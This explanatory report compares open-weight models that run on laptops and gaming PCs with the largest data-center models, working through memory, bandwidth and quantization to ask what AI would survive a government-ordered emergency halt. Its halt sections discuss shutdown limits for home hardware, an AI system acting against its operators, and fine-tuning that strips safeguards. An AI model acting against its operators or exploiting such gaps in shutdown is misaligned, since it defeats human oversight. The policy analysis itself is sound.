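# What AI Can Run on Personal Machines, Compared with the Largest Open Models in Data Centers

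## What is being compared, and what has it to do with switching AI off?

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large file of numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets these numbers, called weights or parameters, and they determine how the model responds to a user. Some developers keep the file on their own servers, so people can only send in questions and get answers back. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an online primer, gives ChatGPT and Claude as examples of such closed models. Other developers release open-weight models, publishing the file so that anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware.

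The largest open-weight models need several data-center chips working together, while smaller ones run on a gaming PC or a laptop. Published comparisons of open and closed AI usually take the best open-weight model of any size. *Open-weight models*, a page of measurements by the research institute Epoch AI, put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. That is a sensible measure for a company choosing a supplier. It may be the wrong one for someone worried about how capable the AI still running would be if governments switched AI systems off in an emergency.

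### What it means to download and run a model

One example is Qwen3.8 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. The company put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026).

Qwen, the Alibaba team that built the model, publishes one-line commands that download the model's files and start it. The computer loads the weights into its memory and splits the user's text into tokens, each a short word or part of one. It then runs the tokens through 64 layers of arithmetic, which produce a score for each of the roughly 248,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Under Qwen's recommended settings, the program picks one of no more than the 20 highest-scoring tokens, with some randomness, adds it to the text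 and repeats the process. A page of output takes many hundreds of repetitions.

Alibaba plays no part in running the model once the download finishes. In Qwen's sample code for a self-hosted copy, requests go to "localhost", the network name for the user's own machine, so the user can keep working without a network connection.

That is also why nobody can recall a downloaded copy. The developer of a closed model can refuse a user's requests or change the model for everyone overnight. A downloaded open-weight model runs without sending its developer any requests to refuse. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that a platform such as Hugging Face could take the files down, but people who already have them can pass them on by other means. People routinely share copies for innocent reasons. For example, Hugging Face hosts a copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* uploaded by a user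 other than the developer. A license governs what people may lawfully do with the files, but withdrawing it would not delete them from anyone's disk. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, calls the release of weights "effectively irreversible", even if somebody later finds a dangerous ability that the developer missed.

The safeguards a developer builds in are no more permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that users can get around them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. So a developer who wants to withhold an ability from users has to do so before release. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own cybersecurity test, the model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to Mint's *Moonshot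 AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). The drop is modest, and no outside group has confirmed the numbers.

### Closed frontier models, large open models and local models

The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date, and those models are currently closed. The size of one example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is not known outside the company, which is usual for closed models. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared frontier models with models that fit on a gaming PC. Its table gave a parameter count for only one frontier model, the June 2023 GPT-4, at 1.8 trillion.

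Large open models are open-weight models, typically with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, that normally need several data-center chips. One recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active. The two numbers differ because the model is a mixture of experts, meaning that most of it is divided into sub-networks called experts, and only a few of them process each token. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, and kept the same design. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 896 experts, with 16 chosen per token and 2 more that are always used. Using so few experts at a time reduces the arithmetic but doesn't save much memory, because the next token may need a different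 16.

Moonshot AI presents K3.1 Pro as close to the frontier. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot is describing its own product and chose which test to feature, but people have results like these in mind when they say that open-weight AI has nearly caught up.

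A local model is an open-weight model that runs on one personal machine, meaning a PC with one consumer graphics card, a laptop or a phone. Qwen3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters and is "dense", which means it uses all of them for every token. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about a hundred times as many parameters in total, but uses only about four times as many per token.

Local models usually run in compressed form. The standard method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. In the Hacker News thread *Qwen 3.8 27B*, the programmer Simon Willison described running that model from a single 17-gigabyte file on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M5 Max chip. The copy of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face comes in 96 files of about that size, roughly 1.6 terabytes in total, even though Moonshot had already quantized the model's weights to about four bits each.

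Kimi and Qwen are both "open", and a survey that records only whether developers released the weights would class them together. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues for also considering access, which depends on whether people have the resources to use the released files. Many researchers who are free to download a model may be unable to run it if it needs a lot of computing power. The paper is about the benefits and risks of release in general, but the distinction between release and access also matters a good deal for an emergency stop, which depends on where copies can run.

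### What a halt is

Much of the detailed work on stopping AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers think advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe unless governments intervene. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines a "Halt" as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, lasting until the field has good grounds to think it can resume safely. It calls the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for imposing a Halt on demand an "Off Switch".

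A moratorium of that kind could last decades and is mostly meant to prevent new models. For models already on people's disks, the relevant event is a narrower one, a deliberate emergency stop of AI systems by shutting off the computers that run them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, distinguish the power to restrict training from the power to restrict inference, or running a finished model. They note that governments would have to concentrate on inference if a dangerous model already existed. An emergency might involve an AI system acting on its own against its operators' wishes, or a criminal using one for a large cyberattack.

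The authorities would first have to find the hardware, then turn it off. Barnett and colleagues regard the second step as technically fairly straightforward so long as the system stays inside data centers. A data center is a large building with an owner, an address and a conspicuous electricity supply, and its advanced chips came through a few suppliers who can say where they shipped them. An order to the operator, or failing that to the power company, would be enough to shut it down.

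If the same system runs on home computers, there is no operator to receive a shutdown order. There are millions of these computers, and they use the same hardware that people buy for games and video editing. Barnett and colleagues are not sure that a shutdown would be feasible at all. They suggest further research into cutting off parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons, and using pervasive cyber weapons. Any of these would do serious damage to people who had nothing to do with the emergency.

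Their ratings of technical readiness show the same contrast. They rate monitoring or restricting AI at data centers "high", meaning that no technological hurdle stands in the way. They rate monitoring or restricting consumer computers "low", which they reserve for measures without even a working prototype. They describe these ratings as preliminary. Still, they want a halt to be possible, so their doubts about home computers are worth taking seriously. In their main plan for a late response to an AI crisis, they hope to exempt consumer machines, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous uses of AI need very little computing power.

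### The argument in five premises

If a halt reaches data centers and not homes, the four-month figure for open-weight models might overstate what would survive one. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A halt works mainly through data centers.
2. The largest open models need data centers.
3. So only local models are beyond a halt.
4. Local models trail the frontier by much more than large open models do.
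5. So the AI that cannot be halted is weaker than open-weight benchmarks suggest.

Only premises 1, 2 and 4 are independent claims. The other two are inferences from them, but each needs its own evidence because it could be wrong even if the claims it is drawn from are true.

The claim that a halt works mainly through data centers rests on policy design and engineering judgment, such as that of MIRI's researchers, rather than on experience. The useful facts are where AI chips are, who controls them, and how quickly an official could turn them off.

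Developers' minimum hardware requirements are a good starting point for judging whether the largest open models need data centers. The catalog page for Kimi K3 in Dell's section of Hugging Face lists one compatible Dell machine, a server with Nvidia B300 chips. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-center chips in its most compact version and 16 GPUs in its full one. But official minimums describe the hardware needed for comfortable use. Demonstrations of such models running on less hardware also count as evidence, and they raise the question of how slow or degraded a model can get before it stops being useful.

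To conclude from this that "only local models are beyond a halt", one must assume that every machine larger than a personal one is in a data center that the authorities can find and close. Exceptions might include a university cluster, a company's server room, a hobbyist's tower with six graphics cards, or a data center in a country that refuses to take part. TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its own chips, so control over Nvidia's customers would not cover every host. Judging the claim therefore requires an inventory of such places and what they can run.

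The evidence comparing local and large open models consists of measurements, mostly of lags. A lag is the time between the first frontier model to reach some score and the first model in another group to reach it. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models for a single top-end gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. This is not directly comparable with the four-month lag for open-weight models in general, because the two estimates come from different dates and benchmarks. Other evidence suggests a narrower gap. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the 27-billion-parameter model scored one point below open-weight models of 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters on this index, which averages several benchmarks.

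The last inference, that the AI that cannot be halted is weaker, depends on how well benchmark scores reflect ability outside the benchmark. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for specific tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the scores imply. Private tests with unpublished questions and tests of factual knowledge can check for this. The scores also usually come from the full-precision model on fast hardware, so the inference depends too on how much quantization degrades the model and how much work a laptop can do in a day. Even a model that is weaker on average could be good enough at finding software vulnerabilities to be dangerous, and a model that is harmless this year could have a dangerous successor that is no larger.

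## What decides which models a personal machine can run?

Memory is the usual obstacle to running a large model at home. The model's weights have to fit in memory that the processor can read quickly, and the speed at which it reads them determines how fast the model generates text. On a gaming PC, the weights go in the graphics card's own memory (VRAM), which is separate from the PC's main memory and much faster. Apple's recent laptops instead have one pool of "unified" memory, which the graphics processor shares with the rest of the machine. A model can also run, more slowly, with part of it in slower memory or spread over several machines, but the limits below are for a model held entirely in one machine's fast memory.

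### Fitting the weights into memory

Eight bits make a byte, so the space that the weights take up is:

> memory for weights, in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually train and publish models at 16 bits per weight. At that precision, Qwen3.8 27B needs 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB of memory, more than any consumer graphics card has. Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduces this to 13.5 GB, which fits on a good gaming card. Rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate, but without it few people could run the model.

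Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes 1.4 TB at 4 bits per parameter, enough to fill the memory of 44 graphics cards with 32 GB each. That figure already includes the easy savings from compression, since Moonshot AI used 4-bit rounding from K3's fine-tuning stage onward. Even at one bit per parameter, the model would take 350 GB, nearly three times the memory of the largest MacBook Pro.

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula gives. Thunder Compute, a cloud provider, puts the memory footprint of Moonshot AI's K3 at roughly 1.56 TB. Part of the difference comes from the number format, MXFP4, which stores an extra 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights and so averages 4.25 bits per weight. That average accounts for about 1.49 TB, and the rest probably comes from parts of the model stored at higher precision. The 17 GB file of Qwen3.8 27B that Willison ran on his laptop averages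 about 5 bits per weight, for similar reasons.

The machine also needs memory for the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far, and for the working space of the program that runs the model. ApX, a website that estimates hardware requirements, puts the total at 17.07 GB on its page *Qwen 3.8 27B*, assuming 4-bit weights and about 8,000 tokens of text: 12.57 GB for weights, 2 GB for the KV cache and 2.5 GB for the running program. (The 12.57 GB is the same 13.5 GB as above, in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger.) ApX also assumes that a model can use 21.6 GB of the memory on a 24 GB data-center card, but only 18 GB on a 24 GB Apple machine, where the operating system and other programs share that memory.

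### How fast the model can write

To produce one token, the processor multiplies numbers by every weight the model uses for that token. The chip has far too little storage for billions of weights, so the processor fetches them from memory again for each token.

Fetching the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic, even on Nvidia's RTX 5090, the fastest gaming card on sale. Gigabyte's specification for one version of the card, *GeForce RTX™ 5090 WINDFORCE 32G*, lists 21,760 processing cores at 2,407 MHz. At two operations per core per clock cycle, that makes about 105 trillion operations a second, not counting the card's specialized AI circuits. A 27-billion-parameter model needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, or 54 billion operations, which would take the card half a millisecond. The same specification lists a 512-bit memory connection that carries 28 gigabits a second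 on each line, or 1,792 GB/s. Reading 13.5 GB of weights at that rate takes 7.5 milliseconds, so the cores are idle most of the time.

So for one user, generating one token at a time, memory bandwidth sets the ceiling:

> maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, provides figures for checking this limit. A dense 70-billion-parameter model takes about 40 GB at roughly 4 bits per weight, and Apple's M4 Max laptop chip reads memory at 546 GB/s. Dividing the bandwidth by the model's size gives a ceiling of just under 14 tokens a second. The article reports 8 to 12 in practice, about 60% to 90% of that ceiling.

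The formula is about as accurate for a graphics card. Muse Glimmer, Meta's open-weight model of about 30 billion parameters, has a language portion of just under 20 GB after quantization, according to Digital Trends. An RTX 5090 could read 20 GB about 90 times a second, and Digital Trends reports that the model generates 74.9 tokens a second on that card. Apple (2026) also attributes the M5 Max's faster token generation in language models to its higher bandwidth than its predecessor, the M4 Max.

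A machine can exceed this ceiling by producing more than one token each time it reads the weights. Meta supplies Muse Glimmer with an accelerator called DFlash that predicts several tokens at once, and Digital Trends reports that it raises the speed on the 5090 from 74.9 to 233.4 tokens a second. In the usual version of this technique, a small, fast helper model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those before the first wrong one. The gain depends on how predictable the text is, so it should be larger for routine code than for unusual prose. Qwen also trained Qwen3.8 27B to predict several tokens ahead.

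A machine reads a prompt faster than it writes an answer because all the prompt's tokens are there from the start, so it can process many of them each time it reads the weights. The limit is then arithmetic speed rather than memory speed. A data center similarly processes many users' requests together for each reading of the weights.

### More parameters without more reading

A mixture-of-experts model also eases the speed limit, because the processor reads only the experts chosen for each token and the parts that every token shares. The formula for speed therefore uses the number of active parameters, while the formula for memory uses the total.

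OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists its size as 63 GB, in a format of about 4 bits per weight. If the model were dense, an M4 Max would have to read all 63 GB for each token and could not reach 9 tokens a second. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports 40 to 60 tokens a second for the actual model. That is about five times as fast as the dense 70-billion-parameter model on the same laptop, though gpt-oss-120B takes up about 50% more memory.

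It also runs well below the maximum speed that memory bandwidth allows. At the model's average of about 4.3 bits per weight, 5.1 billion active parameters take up about 2.7 GB, which would allow around 200 tokens a second. Part of the shortfall is probably because the shared parts of the model are stored at higher precision than the experts, so the machine reads more than 2.7 GB per token. And when each token takes only a few milliseconds, small fixed delays, such as choosing the experts and starting each step of the calculation, take up a larger share of the time. The bandwidth formula is a decent estimate of speed for dense models but only an upper bound for very sparse ones.

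None of this reduces the memory requirement. In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, the developer Ahmad Osman (2026) compared a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, to the dense Qwen3.6 27B. At 4 bits, the larger model needs almost 200 GB of memory and the smaller one needs 13.5 GB. But the larger model reads only 8.5 GB per token, while the smaller one reads all 13.5 GB, so on a machine with enough memory for both, the larger model would have the higher speed limit.

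By the same calculation, Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters come to 52 GB per token at 4 bits. Apple's M5 Max reads 614 GB/s, so a laptop with that chip could generate at most nearly 12 tokens a second if it could hold the whole model. That is slow but usable, and not much below the limit for the dense 70-billion-parameter model on the M4 Max. The largest open models don't run on personal machines because they need too much fast memory, even though an expensive laptop has enough bandwidth to run them at a usable speed.

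### Why long texts take more memory

The KV cache is named for the "keys" and "values" it stores. A language model relates each token to earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. In each attention layer, the program computes a key and a value for every token, each a list of numbers. For a new token, it also computes a query, compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens to measure how relevant each one is, and adds up their values, weighted by relevance. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the program saves them instead of recomputing them for the whole text at every step.

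The saved keys and values take up the same amount of space for every token, so the cache grows in step with the text:

> cache bytes per token = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 is for keys and values, and a "head" is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. According to Qwen's model card, Qwen3.8 27B has 16 layers of this kind, each with 4 key-value heads of 256 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, that makes 65,536 bytes per token. Without special settings, the model can handle up to 262,144 tokens, which is several novels' worth of text. The cache for that much text would take about 17 GB, more than the 4-bit weights.

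If all 64 layers of Qwen3.8 used ordinary attention with no sharing between heads, the cache for a full-length text would be 24 times as large, at over 400 GB. Two design choices make it smaller. First, each attention layer has 24 query heads, and six query heads share one set of keys and values. In the original form of attention, each head would have its own set, so sharing cuts the cache to a sixth. Second, 48 of the layers replace ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a table of fixed size and updates it with each token, rather than saving something new for every token. Based on the dimensions on the model card, the tables for all 48 layers take up about 75 MB at 16 bits, however long the text is.

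Some published estimates don't account for these designs. ApX allows 256 KB of cache per token for Qwen3.8 27B, which matches a count of all 64 layers. Only 16 of those layers save keys and values, so the cache needs a quarter of that space, and ApX's estimate of 2 GB for 8,000 tokens should be closer to 0.5 GB.

A table of fixed size can't preserve every detail of a long text, which is presumably why designers keep some layers of ordinary attention. Kimi K3 has a similar mix. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Moonshot's own fixed-size method, Kimi Delta Attention. The other 24 are every fourth layer and the last one, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. They use multi-head latent attention, which saves one compressed list of numbers per token. Each layer can work out the keys and values for all its heads from that list. This method helps K3 handle texts of up to a million tokens, but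 it doesn't reduce the 1.56 TB of weights.

The memory needed for the cache often limits how long a text a local model can handle. On a 24 GB card with 21.6 GB usable, the weights of Qwen3.8 27B at 4 bits and the running program leave about 6.5 GB for the cache, enough for roughly 100,000 tokens. Willison's 17 GB file, which is larger than an exact 4-bit version, leaves room for about half as many. A full 262,144 tokens would exceed even a 32 GB card by a gigabyte or two, unless the user also stored the cache at lower precision.

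Long texts also slow a model down, since the processor must read the cache as well as the weights for every new token. On an M5 Max, the ceiling for Qwen3.8 27B falls from about 45 tokens a second at the start of a text to about 20 at full length. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports an earlier drop on Apple's M4 and M5 Max, where speeds fall 30% to 50% past about 10,000 tokens. Reading the cache can't explain much of that drop for a model like Qwen3.8, whose cache at 10,000 tokens is about a twentieth the size of its weights. The estimate may be based on models with larger caches, or the software may handle attention over long texts inefficiently.

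### What current machines hold

The table applies these limits to machines on sale, new or used, in the autumn of 2026.

| Machine | Fast memory | Bandwidth | Price | Largest model it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | 8–16 GB, shared | roughly 60–85 GB/s | about $1,000 or more | about 8 billion parameters at 4 bits (4 GB) |
| PC with an RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | about $1,500 for a used card | about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits (20 GB) |
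| PC with an RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | about $6,900 for the card | about 45 billion parameters at 4 bits (25 GB) |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 128 GB, shared | 614 GB/s | $7,399 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 284 billion parameters at 2.3 bits (81 GB); GLM-4.6 (110 GB) at a squeeze |
| Server with eight H100 chips | 640 GB | about 27,000 GB/s | hundreds of thousands of dollars | Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits (520 GB) |
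| Server with eight B300 chips | just over 2,000 GB | about 64,000 GB/s | hundreds of thousands of dollars | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits (1,560 GB) |

The operating system and other apps use much of a phone's memory, so most phones can realistically run a model of about 4 GB, though phones vary and this figure is rough. Osman claims that an iPhone can now run a model as good as GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of 2024, but he doesn't name the local model or any test.

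The price of the used 24 GB RTX 3090 comes from UNIAN's *Експерти назвали 6 вживаних відеокарт*, a Ukrainian summary of a buying guide by XDA Developers. It also lists AMD's RX 7900 XTX, which has the same amount of memory, at $1,000 to $1,200. Both are old gaming cards, and the RTX 3090 dates from 2020. Playtech's *O placă video NVIDIA veche de șase ani poate fi mai bună*, a Romanian article on the RTX 3090, notes that Qwen3.6 27B needs about 19 GB in the program Ollama, which leaves limited room for text. On newer cards with only 16 GB, a model of that size spills over into the PC's slower main memory.

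The newer card has 32 GB, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page. Few models are the right size to fill the extra 8 GB. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists eight models that fit on a 128 GB MacBook Pro, and none of them takes between 19 GB and 57 GB. An owner of a 5090 will mostly run the same models as an owner of a 3090, at nearly twice the speed, and can use the spare memory for longer texts or lighter compression. Meta, for example, offers one version of Muse Glimmer for 24 GB cards and a less compressed one for 32 GB cards.

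The laptop has four times the 5090's memory but about a third of its bandwidth, which suits mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reads only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token. It fits in the laptop's memory because a programmer known as antirez compressed its experts to about 2 bits per weight and left the more sensitive parts at 8. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, takes up 110 GB and leaves much less room. If macOS reserves a quarter of the memory, as ApX assumes for a smaller Apple machine, GLM-4.6 won't fit until the user raises the limit on how much memory a model can use.

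Few laptops are like this one. Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications* lists 128 GB only with the top version of the M5 Max. The basic MacBook Pro, with an M6 chip, has 16 to 32 GB of memory and reads it at up to 170 GB/s. With 32 GB, it could hold Qwen3.8 27B at 4 bits but would generate at most 12 or 13 tokens a second. With 16 GB, it couldn't hold the model comfortably.

Local AI Master, a website for people who run models themselves, gives eight H100 chips with 80 GB each as the minimum for Kimi K2.6, K3's trillion-parameter predecessor. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, but K3 needs 1.4 TB of memory, more than twice what eight of them have. The B300 server that Dell lists for K3 has more than enough. A hobbyist would need 44 RTX 5090 gaming cards to reach 1.4 TB, which would cost about $300,000. Puget Systems' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB 16123* rates the card at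 575 watts, so together they would draw about 25 kilowatts at full load, not counting the computers that hold them.

These prices are unusually high. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that the RTX 5090 sells for $4,920 more than its January 2025 suggested price of $1,999. Amir (2026), in *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000*, relays reports that builders of AI servers are buying the card by the pallet, though the photographs behind that story may be fakes. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices overall had risen 35% in three months. Cheaper cards with a lot of memory have also become more expensive. Intel's Arc Pro B70, which has 32 GB of a slower type of memory, rose from $949 at its March launch to about $1,300 by late August, according to Popular AI's *Arc Pro B70 prices jumped* (2026).

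Laptops show the same trend. The $7,399 in the table is the price of a 16-inch MacBook Pro with the new touchscreen, 128 GB of memory and the smallest disk, based on figures in Engadget's *Apple's new MacBook Pro tops out at $15K*. The price of a fully equipped earlier version rose from $7,349 in March to $10,149 by the end of June, with no change in hardware.

AI data centers are the main reason memory is in short supply. They need high-bandwidth memory, and the three companies that make about 90% of the world's memory chips have shifted production toward it. Engadget cites a projection that data centers will use roughly 70% of the global supply of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, this year. The head of Micron, one of the three companies, expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028.

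The shortage doesn't affect the cards and laptops that people already own, but it makes a rapid rise in the memory of new ones unlikely. Even before the shortage began, the MacBook Pro's maximum memory had stayed at 128 GB since November 2023, while its bandwidth rose by about half, from 400 to 614 GB/s. Over that period, such a laptop became more capable mostly because of better models and tighter compression.

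## How much capability does compressing a model cost?

Quantizing a model to about 4 bits per weight causes little or no loss of accuracy in most tests. At 3 bits and below, losses can be large. They occur mostly in long reasoning and tasks with many steps, so a quick trial can easily miss them.

### How the rounding works

A program that quantizes a model first splits the weights into groups. At 4 bits, a group commonly holds 32, 64 or 128 weights, according to Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*. One common method finds the lowest and highest weight in each group and spaces a fixed number of levels evenly between them. Four bits can number 16 levels, and two bits only 4. The gap between neighboring levels, called the scale, is:

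> scale = (highest weight − lowest weight) ÷ (2^bits − 1)

The program then replaces each weight with the number of the nearest level. The file stores these numbers with each group's scale and lowest value, and the computer uses them to rebuild approximate weights as it runs the model.

A group of six weights from −0.80 to 0.70 has a range of 1.50, so the scale is 1.50 ÷ 15 = 0.10 at 4 bits and 1.50 ÷ 3 = 0.50 at 2 bits.

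| Original weight | Level at 4 bits | Rebuilt weight | Error | Level at 2 bits | Rebuilt weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| −0.34 | 5 | −0.30 | 0.04 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| −0.06 | 7 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.08 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.43 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 0.70 | 15 | 0.70 | 0 | 3 | 0.70 | 0 |

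The average error is about 0.02 at 4 bits and 0.1 at 2 bits. At 2 bits, −0.34 and −0.06 also become the same number.

One extreme weight can make the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the highest weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the 4-bit scale would be 0.52, slightly coarser than the 2-bit scale in the table. With smaller groups, an extreme weight affects fewer others, but the model takes more space because every group needs its own scale. A 16-bit scale adds an eighth of a bit per weight in groups of 128, and half a bit in groups of 32.

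There are also better methods than rounding every weight to the nearest level, because the aim is to preserve the output of a whole layer, which adds up the effects of many weights. GPTQ, a widely used alternative, works through a layer and adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded to offset the errors from those it has. It uses sample text to estimate which errors affect the output most. AWQ also uses sample text, but to find the most important weights, which it rescales so that they lose less precision when rounded.

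These refinements make a big difference. When Lian and colleagues compressed Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to 4 bits, plain rounding lowered its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 11.3 points. GPTQ lowered it by 0.9 points, and AWQ didn't lower it. The sample text mattered too. At 3 bits, the model compressed with GPTQ had 28% accuracy when the sample was Wikipedia text, and 65% when the sample was mathematical reasoning that the uncompressed model had written.

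### Keeping some layers precise, and training for low precision

Mixed schemes give some parts of a model more bits than others. antirez's compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash keeps the sensitive attention layers, shared experts and output layer at 8 bits. Every token passes through these parts, and they take up little of the file. The other experts hold most of the weights, but each handles only some of the tokens, so rounding them more coarsely saves a lot of memory and does less harm. *GAMMA* (2026) tested a method that learns how many bits to give each part of a model. At an average of 3 bits per weight, the method beat uniform 3-bit rounding on all three models in the comparison.

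As a side effect, the names of compressed files can understate how many bits they use per weight. *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, a model card from PrismML, a compression company founded by Caltech researchers, puts a popular "4-bit" build of Qwen3.6 27B at 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" build at 2.8.

Developers can also prepare a model for rounding while they train it. In quantization-aware training, the model does its calculations with rounded weights, and the training process adjusts the precise weights to reduce the resulting mistakes. With a method of this type, Lian and colleagues got 68% average accuracy from Qwen3-4B at 3 bits, compared with 73% for the uncompressed model. This method beat every one they tried that rounds a finished model. But the extra training is expensive for large models.

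Some developers, including OpenAI with gpt-oss-120B and Moonshot AI with Kimi K3, publish the low-precision version as the main release. Someone who downloads such a model can run the same weights the developer tested, with no further loss. The published scores already reflect any capability lost to rounding.

### What developers report about their own models

According to Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the compressed 19.7 GB build for 32 GB graphics cards loses 0.2% compared with the full-precision model, and the 16.8 GB build for 24 GB graphics cards loses 1.0%. These are averages over 15 benchmarks that the model card doesn't list individually. Meta also found little or no degradation on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line, but it gives no separate numbers for these.

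PrismML compressed a model much further. Its two Bonsai models are versions of Qwen3.6 27B in which nearly every weight has only two or three possible values. In the 1-bit version, each of these weights is −1 or +1 times a scale shared by its group. The "ternary" version also allows zero. The company compared both with the original and a few ordinary compressed builds, again on 15 benchmarks.

| Version of Qwen3.6 27B | Actual bits per weight | Size | Average score |
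|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 16 | 54 GB | 85.1 |
| Ordinary "4-bit" build | 5.2 | 17.6 GB | 85.0 |
| Ordinary "2-bit" build | 2.8 | 9.4 GB | 72.7 |
| Ternary Bonsai | 1.71 | 5.9 GB | 80.5 |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1.125 | 3.9 GB | 76.1 |

The 5.9 GB is a theoretical size. Current software stores each three-way value in 2 bits, so the actual file takes about 7.2 GB.

PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* reports that the 1-bit model retains 90% of the original's performance and calls mathematics and coding "nearly untouched". The model scores 91.7 in mathematics, down from 95.3, and 81.9 in coding, down from 88.7. In tool use, its score falls from 80.0 to 66.0, which means it fails 34% of the tests, compared with 20% for the original. That difference would matter much more for an agent that makes dozens of tool calls in a row than for a chatbot.

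PrismML's results show that the ordinary 2-bit build loses much more in mathematics and programming than on multiple-choice exam questions. Its score falls from the original model's 93.4 to 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, a set of such questions, but from 93.3 to 57.5 on the 2026 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 87.8 to 56.4 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. A user who asked it only a few factual questions might therefore conclude that compression had done little harm.

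These companies want people to use their compressed models, and PrismML chose the rival builds that make Bonsai look good. But PrismML's finding that the 4-bit build loses almost no capability is more credible because it doesn't help the company's own product.

### Independent tests of reasoning

Independent results at 4 bits mostly agree with the developers' own. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) classed losses of up to 1% as "lossless" and losses of 3% or more as "risky". With the best methods, 4-bit weights were close to lossless and 3-bit weights were risky. Lian and colleagues also found little or no loss at 4 bits for Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its average on the six reasoning benchmarks stayed within a point of the original or rose above it, depending on the method. At 3 bits, one method lowered the average by 0.1 points and another by 10.4. They used only 100 questions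 per benchmark, and 30 for AIME, so a difference of a point or two means little.

The number of bits alone is a poor guide to how much capability a compressed model loses. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 76 compressed versions of models from five families and found that versions with the same number of bits ranged from nearly intact to badly damaged. The damage depended on the size of the model, the rounding method and the task.

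At 2 bits, a model's reasoning breaks down. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined the reasoning of two compressed Qwen3 models and identified two main problems, "path-finding failure" (roughly, the model can't find a way to the answer) and "commitment failure" (roughly, it can't settle on one). The paper used only GPTQ-style rounding and notes that more advanced methods might do better, which would fit PrismML's results.

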